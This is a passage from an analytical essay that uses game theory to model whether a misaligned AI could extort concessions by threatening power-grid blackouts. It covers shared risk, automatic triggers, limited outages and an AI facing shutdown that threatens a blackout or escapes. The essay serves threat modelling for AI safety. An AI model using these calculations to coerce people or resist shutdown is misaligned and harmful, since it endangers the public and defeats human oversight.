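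If the AI's copies acted separately, the copy making a demand might not be able to speak for the others. Language models also usually choose their words partly by a weighted random draw, so two copies in the same situation can do different things. Even a single copy could not be certain what it would do after a refusal, which is perhaps the closest an AI comes to the problem of self-control.

Small chances of this kind could add up. If each copy independently had a 1% chance of causing a blackout after a refusal, 23 copies would bring the total just above people's critical risk of 20%. If all the copies made the same decision, the total would stay at 1% however many there were. Copies of one model have the same training, so they would probably be closer to deciding alike than to deciding independently, though different instructions or information could make their decisions differ. Using many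 copies is therefore a less dependable way to create risk than their number suggests.

### Would people believe it had lost control?

People might find it hard to believe that an AI capable enough to threaten a national grid had lost control of anything, and they would know that it gained by saying so. Schelling noted that a government does not normally advertise its own failings to an enemy, and thought that a threatener could keep the other side guessing about events but not about his own motives. Engineers can check an AI's claim that it cannot be sure how far a grid failure will spread, but its word is poor evidence that it cannot be sure what it will do itself.

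The AI's skill could weaken the first claim too. The better it understood the grid, the better it could pick a disturbance that looked dangerous but that it knew would stop. Every step would then be under its control again, and Powell's objection would apply. People who suspected this would take the disturbance less seriously. Their suspicion could be wrong, because a system can be very good at planning and still lack the data to predict how a grid would behave at a given time.

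Leaders might also doubt an AI's claim to have lost control of its other copies. Pauly and McDermott cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders tend to see an opponent as more united and better coordinated than it is. Leaders who make this mistake about rival governments, whose quarrels are visible, would probably assume that identical copies of one program were acting together.

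If people did believe that the copies were out of control, they would have less reason to comply, since the copy they were bargaining with could not promise that the others would stop. They would also have a strong reason to shut down every copy they could find. Schelling's box avoids the problem because it keeps running no matter what its owner wants but stops once the enemy complies. A disturbed grid is more like this box than a crowd of independent copies is. If the AI stopped interfering, operators could start repairs and the danger would fall, although a failure that had already begun to spread might cause a general blackout before anyone could agree to the demand.

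## Handing the decision to an automatic trigger

In the worked example, the AI backs down after a refusal because it can still choose, and 6 is better than 0. Suppose that before making its demand, it had set up a mechanism it could not stop, which would cause the blackout if people refused. Its preferences after a refusal would then make no difference. People who knew about the mechanism would comply, and the AI would get 10 instead of 6. This outcome is also subgame perfect, because the AI has no move left after a refusal.

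A commitment device removes or penalises one's own option to back down. The standard example is a driver in the game of chicken who throws his steering wheel out of the window. This works only if the other driver sees him do it and the first driver has no spare. In Slantchev's more formal terms, the loss of choice has to be observable and irreversible.

Slantchev works through a small crisis game to show what such a move is worth. Each side can escalate or hold back. A side that escalates alone gets 1 and the other gets −1. Both get −5 if both escalate, and 0 if neither does. If neither side can commit itself, he expects each to escalate one time in five and get −0.2 on average. If one side can first rule out holding back, the other does better to hold back and lose 1 than to escalate and lose 5, so the committed side gets 1. The game lets only one side commit itself, and if both did, both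 would get −5.

### Tying one's hands

A threatener can also keep the option to back down but attach a large penalty to it. With a penalty of 7, the AI would get −1 from backing down after a refusal and 0 from causing the blackout, so it would cause the blackout.

The political scientist James Fearon calls this tying hands, and contrasts it with sinking costs, which means spending money in advance, for instance on mobilising troops. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997), the penalty comes from a leader's own public, which punishes failure to carry out a threat. Leaders in his model never bluff by creating such a penalty and then giving way when challenged. They also do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon admitted that the lack of bluffing was a puzzle, since the reasoning behind it does not seem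 to hold in every real case.

An AI that backs down doesn't risk losing an election, as a president might. It could stake its reputation, but that is worth little to an AI that might manage only one general blackout. It is hard to think of anything else it could forfeit that it would value more than the 6 it keeps by backing down. An AI that wanted to commit itself would therefore probably have to remove the option of backing down.

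### Kahn's doomsday machine

The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined the extreme case in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, in a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He supposed that a country spends about $10 billion to build a device that can destroy all human life, buries it thousands of feet underground, and links it to a computer and to hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode on the country's territory, the computer sets the device off.

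Kahn also described a version for lesser offences, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. The United States would publish a detailed list of things the Soviet Union must not do, keep the computer informed about world affairs, and announce that any violation would end the world. This version is closer to extortion, because the list could contain any demand.

Kahn argued against such machines. He expected the Soviets to rush to build their own, and the two sides' lists of forbidden acts would then clash, since the first rule on each would probably forbid the other side to have a doomsday machine. Many people would see the machine as the most provocative act short of an attack. But his main objection was the lack of control. If deterrence failed, or something went wrong, the machine would kill too many people too automatically, and nobody could step in. He thought most leaders would sooner come close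 to surrendering, or run a large risk of surprise attack, than buy one. He had once worried that some colonel would order a doomsday machine, but everybody he discussed it with found the idea unacceptable.

*Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a compendium of Kahn's writings, reproduces his list of what a deterrent should be: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. Being inexorable conflicts with being controllable, because the harder a response is to stop, the less anyone controls it.

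Some of Kahn's reasons against building a doomsday machine would not restrain a misaligned AI. Leaders recoil from a device aimed at their own population, but an AI that did not value human lives would not. Kahn also thought the superpowers would never build the machine because both had a great deal to lose. He expected less caution from a country "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all". His objection about control does apply to the AI, which would also lose everything if its trigger went off by mistake.

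### What Perimeter did

The Soviet Union did build a system, Perimeter, that people often compare to Kahn's machine. It is better known as Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how it worked. Once someone activated it, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

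A person still made the final decision in Perimeter, so it was a case of delegation, which Slantchev treats as milder and more plausible than an automatic response. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the dangers of interacting AI systems, calls Perimeter automated and describes its purpose as guaranteeing a launch, but an officer who refused would have broken that guarantee.

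Perimeter was also defensive, meant to ensure that the Soviet Union could retaliate even if an American first strike killed its leaders. Moscow kept it secret during the Cold War, so it can have done little to make Soviet threats more believable. Long before it existed, the Soviet leader Khrushchev tried to use the idea of an automatic launch as a threat, a claim he could make whether or not it was true. According to Slantchev, he told the Americans that it made no difference which side cared more about Berlin, because in a military confrontation the Soviet rockets would fly automatically.

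A false alarm in September 1983 shows why governments have kept a person in charge. A Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a computer error and did not pass the warning on. If the response had been automatic, nobody could have made that judgement.

### An experiment on automatic nuclear threats

No government is known to have backed a demand with a fully automatic nuclear system. To find out how people might react to such a threat, Schwartz and Horowitz presented a hypothetical case to members of the British public and Members of Parliament.

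Participants read a scenario set in 2030, in which the war in Ukraine formally ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. One group read that Putin would make the final decision. Another read that Russian AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and that a computer, rather than Putin, would have the final say. Both groups also read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order.

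Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked. They also said whether they would support Britain joining the attack, which measured how well the threat deterred them.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran the study three times. After the first survey, they dropped the wording about who had the final say because it might have exaggerated the contrast. There were too few MPs to divide into groups, so each MP read both threats, in random order. The table shows what changed when the threat was automatic.

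| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number surveyed | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | higher | no significant difference (about 39% for both threats) |
| Willingness to back down | higher | slightly higher, but not statistically significant | support for attacking about 9 points lower |
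| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | over 13 points higher | higher | no significant difference |

In the first survey, 20% strongly opposed the attack when the threat was automatic, compared with 10.9% under the ordinary threat, which left the final decision to Putin. But 42% to 47% supported the attack under both threats. The automatic threat did not make people significantly more afraid of Russia or more supportive of military spending than the ordinary threat did.

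A third group in the public surveys read a vaguer threat that did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, people found both explicit threats more credible than the vague one and were more willing to back down in response to them. But compared with the vague threat, the automatic one also increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. A country that makes an automatic threat might therefore win one dispute but face a better-armed opponent in the next.

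Schwartz and Horowitz call their evidence "somewhat inconsistent". The public found the automatic threat more believable, but in the second survey they were not clearly more willing to give in to it. MPs were more willing to give in, though they did not find the threat any more believable. The researchers suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automatic threat, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer as they might with Putin. They also suggest that MPs might find it easier to explain to voters why they backed down if they could point to something unprecedented. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an essay on the results, they describe the changes as meaningful but modest.

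The experiment's main weakness as evidence about an AI's threat is that participants did not have to judge whether the automatic system existed, because the scenario said intelligence agencies had confirmed it. Schwartz and Horowitz did this deliberately, to compare two strong threats, and they note that doubt could make an automatic threat less effective. The results therefore apply to cases where people already believe in the trigger. Russia's threat was also mainly meant to stop NATO from acting, whereas the AI would need to make people act, which is harder. Schwartz and Horowitz expect automation to help with both kinds of threat, but they tested only one scenario.

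### A trigger that sometimes fires by mistake

Slantchev explains that an automatic response cannot be free of error because a warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to something innocent, such as a satellite falling into the atmosphere. During the Cold War, the American air force kept bombers in the air but limited the harm a mistake could do. The planes flew to holding points outside Soviet territory and went home unless they received an explicit order to attack, so a broken radio could not start a war. An automatic trigger lacks this protection if a mistake can set it off.

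Suppose the AI's trigger always fires after a refusal, and also fires 5% of the time when people have complied. If people comply, the AI gets 9.5 on average instead of 10. If they refuse, it gets 0. Without a threat it would get 6, so the threat gives it a higher average payoff only if the chance of compliance is above 6/9.5, or about 0.63.

| Chance that the trigger fires although people complied | AI's average if people comply | Chance of compliance the AI needs |
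|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 8 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 6 | 1.00 |

An AI that threatened only a 0.25 risk of a blackout needed about a 0.27 chance of compliance, so a trigger that makes the blackout certain is a much larger gamble. A trigger that automatically imposed the 0.25 risk would stop the AI from backing out after a refusal, without raising the chance of compliance it needed. At these payoffs, even an AI that could bind itself perfectly would do better to bind itself to a moderate risk than to a certain blackout.

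The risk of the trigger firing by mistake makes little difference to people. If they knew the trigger was real, complying would give them −4.8 on average instead of −4, still far better than the −20 from refusing. If they were unsure, complying would be the better choice once they thought the chance that it was real was above about 0.21, compared with 0.2 for a trigger that never misfired.

The AI might keep the trigger running after people lifted the restriction, to stop them from bringing it back, and the risk of a mistake would then grow over time. If the 5% risk applied every month, the chance of getting through ten months without a blackout would be just under 60%. The AI's average would fall below 6, so it would have done better never to make the threat, even though people gave in at once.

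A trigger also needs a deadline. Slantchev notes that without one, a threat meant to make someone act gives them every reason to stall. But a government that had decided to comply might still miss the deadline. If the deadline could be extended, people might get the trigger called off. If it could not, and a willing government had a one in ten chance of missing it, the AI would need a probability of about 0.70 that people would decide to comply, counting the 5% mistakes as well. People could also exploit a fixed rule through what Slantchev calls salami tactics, a series of steps each too small to set off the response. For example, they might officially lift the restriction and then bring it back a little at a time.

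Keeping a person in the loop reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. Hammond and colleagues describe an American missile-defence system that shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. Wohlstetter reports that Kahn asked people whether they would prefer a deterrent that no enemy could destroy but that had a 1% risk of starting a war by accident, or one that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. Most were wary enough of the small risk of accident to choose the second.

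### Programs that read each other's code

Software might be able to bind itself more firmly than a government can, because a parliament can repeal its own laws, while a program follows its rules until someone changes them. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI agents could serve as commitment devices, with both good and bad results. It would be easier to trust a secret to an AI that had provably bound itself to erase it than to a person, who cannot forget at will. The same ability would make extortion easier. Ransomware gangs, for example, would be paid more often if victims could be sure of getting their files back.

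Game theorists have studied such commitments when the other side can inspect them. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player hands in a program that plays for him, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. He called an equilibrium between such programs a program equilibrium. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, ordinary players would cheat each other. But a player can hand in a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. If both players do so, both programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by handing in a different one.

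Programs can also use what they read in each other's code to make demands. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), a forum post that builds on Tennenholtz's idea, gives the example of two AIs, Alice and Bob, that bargain with each other. Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. Bob can protect himself by choosing a program that provably never gives in to such a demand.

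In the worked example, people could protect themselves in the same way. If they had irrevocably committed to refusing, and the AI knew it, the AI would get 0 by setting up a trigger and 6 by doing nothing, so it would do nothing. If the AI had committed first and people knew it, they would do better to comply. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before the other does, which the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has called a commitment race. If both commit without knowing that the other has, there is a blackout that neither wanted.

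The forum post also describes the danger that an AI might deliberately avoid learning what the other side has committed to, to show that the other side cannot influence it. If both sides did this, they could easily lock in conflicting demands. One commenter suggested softer rules, under which each side destroys part of the other's share in proportion to how far it falls short. In his example, two sides that each demand 51% end up with 47% each instead of nothing.

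These models fit bargaining between AIs better than a dispute between an AI and a country. The forum post assumes that every commitment is fully credible, though it acknowledges that real ones would not be. A government has no code to read, so if it announced that it would never give in to extortion, an AI would have reason to doubt that the policy would survive a long blackout. People might be able to inspect the AI's program more closely than it could inspect their intentions, so the AI might find it easier to prove a commitment than they would.

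### Showing the trigger without losing it

To influence people's answer, the AI has to tell them about the trigger. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, which borrowed Kahn's idea, the Soviet leader installs a doomsday machine but doesn't reveal it right away. Ellsberg recounts, in a passage carried by the broadcaster WTTW, that a rogue American commander sends out bombers before the machine is announced, and one of them sets it off. A hidden trigger harms the AI as much as an announced one would, without influencing anyone's answer.

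Announcing a trigger does not prove that it exists. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that states would have trouble proving to each other that they had one. A government would not share its source code, because the enemy might find a weakness in it, and a government without an automatic system could gain by pretending to have one. An AI would have the same reason to pretend. It would not need to convince people completely, but if an AI without a trigger would make the same claim, the claim alone should not change anyone's estimate of how likely the trigger is to exist.

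Kahn's machine was underground, where even an enemy who knew all about it could not reach it. An AI has no territory of its own, so its trigger would depend on machines and networks that people own, maintain and can disconnect. Any proof that the trigger existed would help them look for it, and they could then try to remove it instead of complying or refusing. Suppose that success would leave them at 0 and that failure would cause the blackout. Trying would be better than complying as long as the chance of failure was below 0.24, and that chance would probably fall as the AI revealed more. The AI would want to reveal enough to be believed but not enough to be stopped, and that might be impossible.

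The AI would also have to prove that it could not switch the trigger off, because otherwise people would expect it to back down. Engineers could examine the trigger's program and confirm that it had no stop command, but they could not easily rule out other ways for the AI to interfere with it. They would suspect that an AI clever enough to build the trigger could also have left itself a way out.

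The forum post mentions interpretability tools, methods for working out what is happening inside a model, as a possible way for AIs to verify one another's commitments. People might one day use such tools to check whether an AI could or would back down. But people with enough access to examine an AI this closely could probably also alter it or shut it down, so the AI could offer this proof only by giving them that power.

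Hammond and colleagues recommend limiting the kinds of commitment that AI agents can make and keeping people in the loop where the stakes are high. They also note that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. An override can therefore weaken threats as well as catch errors. If the operators of a grid can stop an automatic process, and the AI knows it, a threat that relies on that process becomes less believable.

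## Limited damage in place of total damage

An AI that wants a restriction lifted could cut power to one district for a few hours, rather than threaten the whole grid, and announce that more cuts will follow until people give way. The AI decides each time whether to strike again, and because each outage harms it only a little, people have less reason to think it would hold back. This threat needs neither a shared risk of disaster nor a trigger that the AI cannot stop.

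### What a small outage gains and loses

Suppose a local outage lowers the AI's payoff by 1 and people's by 5, and people have just refused the AI's demand. The AI gets 6 if it does nothing. If it causes the outage, it gets 5 if people still refuse and 9 if they comply. Compliance is worth 4 to the AI, so the outage is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of compliance by more than 0.25. A general blackout lowers the AI's payoff by 6, so it would have to raise that chance by more than 1.5, which is impossible.

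People cannot undo an outage that has already happened, so it should affect their answer only by changing what they expect next. If they expect at most one more, they lose 4 by complying and 5 times the chance of that outage by refusing, so they should comply only if they put the chance above 0.8. If they think each outage would be followed by another with that same probability, they have to count the later ones too, and the threshold falls to about 0.44.

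The table keeps to a single further outage and varies its size.

| People's loss from one outage | The AI's loss | Chance of another outage above which people comply | Rise in the chance of compliance the AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| 20 (general blackout) | 6 | 0.20 | 1.50 (impossible) |

A threat of smaller harm is easier to believe, because the AI needs less in return for carrying it out, but it also gives the AI less leverage. If an outage caused people a loss of less than 4, they would not give in even if they were certain that another was coming. The AI could improve on these figures by cutting off places it does not need, if there were any.

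### Powell's model of limited punishment

An outage can make compliance more likely only if it changes what people expect, and backward induction suggests that it might not. If everybody knew that the AI could cause at most three outages, the AI would be in the chain store's position. The last outage would not be worth causing, so neither would the first two. This conclusion changes, as it did for the store, once people are unsure what the AI prefers.

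Powell's objection to brinkmanship was that rational leaders leave nothing to chance. His alternative, in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation* (1989), models states that inflict limited damage to make the threat of further damage more credible. The two sides bargain in turns, and the model depends on neither having full information about the other.

In a later book chapter, *The strategy of limited retaliation* (1990), Powell gives a reason to keep the punishment small. A state that has suffered limited damage may restrain its reply for fear of losing what it has left, while a state that has lost everything has little reason to hold back. After a local outage, people would still have the rest of the grid to protect, but this would restrain them only if they believed the AI could do worse.

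A two-round example, much simpler than Powell's model, shows how causing one outage can make the threat of a second believable. Suppose people think there is a 30% chance that the AI is determined, meaning that it loses nothing from outages and would cause a second if they refused its demand again. Otherwise it is an ordinary AI, which loses 1 from each outage and would not cause a second, because there is no third round to influence. The ordinary AI might still cause the first outage to make people think it is determined.

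If ordinary AIs never caused outages, people would take an outage as proof that the AI was determined, and they would comply. Any ordinary AI could then gain 4 for a loss of 1 by causing an outage too. If ordinary AIs always caused outages, people would learn nothing from one, so they would still put the chance that the AI was determined at 30% and refuse. In equilibrium, an ordinary AI causes an outage about 11% of the time, which leaves people 80% sure after an outage that the AI is determined. At 80%, they lose 4 on average whether they comply or refuse. They comply one time in four, which is just often enough to offset the 1 that an ordinary AI loses from an outage. The outage therefore makes the threat far more believable, but the threat still fails three times out of four.

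Powell's own results are similarly mixed. States in his model tend to prefer smaller, less destructive options, but having them may make a nuclear exchange more likely, since each side then has an option it is willing to use. Uncertainty can strengthen deterrence considerably. He also found that the ability to attack the opponent's weapons is worth having even if it cannot limit the total damage the opponent could do. For people, the nearest equivalent would be closing some of the AI's routes to the grid while knowing that others remained.

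### Showing ability and showing resolve

A demonstration attack is one that someone carries out mainly to show what he could do. It can be evidence of ability, resolve (how much loss or risk a side will accept to get its way), or both, and people would need evidence of both before they complied. If they thought there was a 90% chance that the AI could cause another outage and a 90% chance that it would if it could, the chance of another outage would be 81%, barely above the threshold of 80%.

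In June 1945 a group of scientists chaired by James Franck proposed that the United States show the atomic bomb to the world on a desert or a barren island before using it on a city. That would have proved the bomb worked without proving that anyone was willing to drop it on people. Nixon's bombing of Hanoi at Christmas 1972 was evidence of both the ability to bomb the city heavily and the willingness to do it. Erik Gartzke (2013) notes in *The Myth of Cyberwar* that Nixon could have threatened heavy bombing at any time, but the threat to resume it was more credible because the city had just suffered it.

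Resolve is harder to show because the evidence has to be something that an unresolved side would not do. This is why game theorists treat a sunk cost, a loss the threatener has already taken and cannot recover, as a signal. An AI that gives up 1 to cause an outage shows that it expects to gain more than 1 from doing so, but not that it would give up 6. Unlike throwing away the steering wheel, the loss does not change the AI's later incentives, because it will lose 1 in the next outage whether or not it has already caused one.

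An outage that did not harm the AI would be good evidence that it could cause more of the same and would have no reason not to. To make people believe its threat of a general blackout, it would have to cut off something it visibly needed. Its dependence on the grid makes that threat hard to believe, but would also make such an outage stronger evidence that the AI was willing to harm itself.

### The Ukrainian power cuts of 2015 and 2016

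The best-known power cuts caused by hackers happened in Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies, and engineers restored the supply within six hours. On 17 December 2016, another attack cut power to part of Kyiv, about a fifth of the city's consumption, and engineers restored it in roughly an hour.

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days of the first attack. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over the two attacks and several others. Russia has denied involvement, and nobody made a public demand in connection with either power cut.

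Observers have therefore had to guess what the attacks meant. Some took the first as revenge for the sabotage, a month earlier, of power lines to Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014. The sabotage had left most of the peninsula without power. Others thought that Russia was using Ukraine as a testing ground, or was showing Western governments what it could do to their grids. Analysts at the security company Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers in Kyiv had tried and failed to cause lasting physical damage. If so, the outage was short by accident, and its length was not a sign of restraint.

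The two cases are weak evidence about coercion. They showed that somebody could turn off the power. Nobody has traced a Ukrainian concession to them, but without a demand, Ukraine had nothing in particular to concede.

No one appears to have openly cut power as a signal in 2025 or 2026. The closest case is the outage in Caracas in January 2026, during the American raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump suggested afterwards that American expertise had turned off the lights. But that outage helped soldiers capture Maduro by force, whereas a signal would have been meant to get the Venezuelan government to act itself.

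### Whether one attack predicts the next

Gartzke argues that cyberattacks are a poor means of coercion. He accepts that shutting down a power grid could be tremendously costly, but expects people to repair most such damage quickly and fairly cheaply. He thinks past losses should have little direct effect on later policy unless they reveal abilities the victim must allow for in future. This is close to Powell's reasoning, so their disagreement is about whether one cyberattack is good evidence of another.

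Gartzke thinks attackers usually can't demonstrate a cyberattack capability without losing it, and calls such capabilities "use and lose." He imagines a foreign power that can disable another country's mobile phones at will. The other country should suspect a bluff if the power merely claims this ability, but proof would show the country which weaknesses to repair. Knowing that the United States had stealth aircraft, by contrast, did not help its enemies much to shoot them down. In *Making Sense of Cyberwar* (2014), a policy brief for the journal *International Security*, Gartzke adds that even an attacker who has succeeded before will be tempted to bluff, and that giving in to unverified threats invites many false claims.

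With the example's payoffs, this objection can be decisive. Suppose operators who had studied the first outage had a 0.3 chance of closing every route the AI could use for another. Even if people were sure of the AI's resolve, the chance of a second outage would be at most 0.7. That is below the 0.8 needed if people expect at most one more outage, but above the 0.44 needed if they expect a series.

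An AI that announced itself would still have this problem, because operators would then know to look for an attacker instead of a fault. Speed might help it. Gartzke was writing in 2013 about human attackers, who can need months to find a new way in. If an AI found new weaknesses as fast as operators repaired old ones, its ability would be more like the stealth aircraft, and one outage would be fair evidence that it could cause another. Evidence about states cannot show how fast an AI would find weaknesses, which would also depend on how many routes to the grid people had left open.

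Borghard and Lonergan, in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, raise two further difficulties. A state that wants to retaliate with a cyberattack may not have a suitable one ready, and if it does, it cannot be sure of the effect. This uncertainty matters even more to an AI that relies on the grid it attacks. If one local outage in ten spread into a general blackout that left the AI with nothing, the AI would need the outages that stayed local to raise the chance of compliance by about 0.42 instead of 0.25.

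### Who is making the demand

"Coercion requires attribution", Gartzke writes, and he asks how anyone could surrender "to no one in particular". An AI that announced itself and stated its demand would remove most of this difficulty. The victims of the attack on the Ukrainian grid, by contrast, had to work out who had attacked them and why.

People would still need a reason to believe the announcement. Power cuts happen every day for ordinary reasons, and a hoaxer could claim one afterwards. Even a real attack by an AI might have a person behind it, as the JadePuffer extortion did, and a government would deal with a criminal gang differently from a misaligned AI. An AI could prove its claim better by naming the time and place beforehand, but the warning would help operators prevent the outage.

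Announcing itself would also expose the AI to reprisals. According to International Security, the few known cases of cyberwar involved capable countries attacking much weaker ones, which suggests that such attacks work best when the attacker has other forces to deter a response. An AI would have no army, so hiding might be its main protection. If an outage led people to find and shut down the AI one time in ten, the calculation would be the same as for an outage that spread, and the AI would again need a rise of 0.42. If people succeeded more than one time in three, the outage would not be worth causing, even if they always complied when they failed to shut the AI down.

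An attack can also make the victim less willing to settle. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 hoping to fight a limited war and negotiate a compromise. Gartzke notes that its leaders underestimated how strongly the raid would mobilise the American public. In the example, people lose 4 by complying. If anger at the first outage raised that loss to 5, the threat of another like it would no longer give them a reason to comply.

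### How often such attacks win concessions

In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), the political scientist Brandon Valeriano reports that disruption, espionage and attacks meant to degrade an opponent's systems usually fail to produce political concessions. Those that succeed tend to accompany other pressure, such as sanctions or military threats. In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen studied cyber operations between 2000 and 2016. They found few attacks that sought a dramatic effect, and concluded that attacks neither provoke further attacks nor deter them.

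Of the 272 operations in their data, 148 were espionage, 89 were disruption and only 35 were attempts to degrade an opponent's systems. Spies usually try to stay unnoticed, so their failure to win concessions is weak evidence about attackers who ask for them. The 35 attempts at degradation are closer to what an AI would be doing, and they won concessions more often. Comment Central's *Cyber Strategy*, a critical review of the book Valeriano wrote with Jensen and Ryan Maness, quotes the book's finding that concessions tend to come only from costly and complex attacks of this kind. The reviewer also complains that the book compares cyber operations with success rates from other fields, such as an estimate of 7% for terrorism, without mentioning that those rates are disputed.

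Some theorists think the success rate is low because of what networks are good for. *The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar* (2026), published by Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarises their view that cyberspace is better suited to exploiting an opponent's weaknesses than to coercing him. An AI that could get into systems it is barred from might then do better to use them quietly than to bargain for permission. The agents in the Hugging Face and Australian cases acted quietly in this way.

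The record may also reflect the difficulty of coercion in general more than the limits of network attacks. According to an article on the defence site War on the Rocks, countless studies have found that coercion routinely fails, whatever the tool. If so, an AI's announcement would make its demand clearer without making success likely. Ransomware criminals do collect from some victims, but the files stay locked until the victim pays or recovers them another way. A power cut ends when engineers repair the fault, so the AI would have to keep causing new cuts.

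The evidence on blackout threats lacks the cases that matter most. In *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology*, Valeriano and Jensen ask why even powerful states at war have avoided cyber operations with physical consequences, and whether fear or uncertainty explains it. Because states have held back, researchers have very few cases of anyone turning off a country's power through its networks, and none in which the attacker repeated the outage until the victim answered an explicit demand. Data on attacks would also miss any threat that succeeded without one. The studies give good reason to doubt that a single outage would gain an AI much, but they are a weaker basis for predicting how people would respond to the fifth or the tenth.

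## An AI with nothing left to lose

A threat to cause a small outage is more credible than a threat to cause a general blackout because the AI would lose less by carrying it out. By the same reasoning, even the threat of a general blackout would be credible if the AI had nothing left to lose. Suppose people have decided to shut the AI down for good, and it threatens a blackout unless they reverse the decision. If they refuse, it will be shut down whether or not it causes the blackout, so on this view it could credibly make any threat, however self-destructive.

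### Changing the 6 to a 0

In the worked example, an imminent shutdown reduces the AI's payoff of 6 to 0 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. The table includes some values between 6 and 0.

| What the AI keeps if it backs down | Its critical risk | Chance of compliance it needs before threatening a certain blackout | What it loses by striking after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 6 |
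| 3 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | any chance at all | 0 |

An AI with nothing to lose would hold firm through any risk short of certain disaster, as long as it saw some chance that people would give in. When it had 6 to protect, it had reason to keep Schelling's black box running only if it expected people to give in within 50 days, but with nothing to protect it would never have a reason to switch the box off.

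But if the shutdown ended the danger, people would only have to hold out until the scheduled date. At a 1% risk of a blackout each day, waiting a week carries a total risk of just under 7%. That is well below the 20% at which complying becomes the better choice, so they would refuse and wait. To change their minds, the AI would have to raise the daily risk above 3%, and its own payoffs would give it no reason not to.

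The right-hand column helps the AI less. After a refusal, it gets 0 whether it strikes or backs down. Subgame perfection ruled out the threat when the AI had 6 to keep, but now it allows both plans, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one over the other.

Desperation therefore explains why an AI would gamble, but not why it would take revenge. A gamble can succeed if people give in while the danger lasts, but revenge comes after their final answer, when it can no longer win the AI anything. Even so, the view has some merit, because an AI with nothing left to lose would need only the slightest motive for revenge, while an AI with 6 to protect would need a motive worth more than 6.

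### What could break the tie

A slight motive could also make backing down the better choice. An AI that wanted a disease cured could hope that researchers would carry on without it, and a blackout would set them back. An AI's payoff after a shutdown is exactly 0 only if it cares solely about its own running or about things that nobody else would do.

Apart from revenge, an AI facing shutdown might strike because a blackout could delay the shutdown or let it escape in the confusion. If the AI saw a 3% chance of this and valued it at 10, striking would be worth 0.3 to it, which is better than 0. Likewise, a threat was useful to the AI that hoped to rebuild after a collapse only if it put its chance of success between 6% and 10%. If that AI faced shutdown, a threat would be useful to it at any chance below 10%.

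The AI might instead value harming the party it threatened. People often give up money to punish those who treat them badly. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the split, which leaves both with nothing. Many players reject low offers from strangers they will never meet again. A model trained on human writing might have picked up a similar tendency, but the way people play the game cannot show whether it has.

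An AI might also strike out of concern for other copies of itself, so that people would hesitate to shut them down. This is the chain store's reasoning about reputation. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, describes two extremes of how much a copy might care about the others. A copy with "equal caring" values resources that go to another copy as much as its own, while one with "zero caring" is indifferent to what the others get.

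An AI that doesn't care about its copies at all is still indifferent between striking and holding back. Caring about them as much as itself could break that tie, but then the AI still has something to lose. Suppose the copies' prospects are worth 3 to it, and a blackout has a two in three chance of ending them because people would hunt the copies down. Striking would then be worthwhile only if it more than tripled the prospects of any copies that survived.

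An AI is less likely to make such a sacrifice for later models. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, which is about AIs that hide misaligned goals, argues that such an AI could not count on its successors. Their goals would probably differ from its own, and developers could make this more likely by changing the training data between models. An AI that cared about its own fate would also gain nothing if a successor succeeded.

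### Leaders who expect to fall

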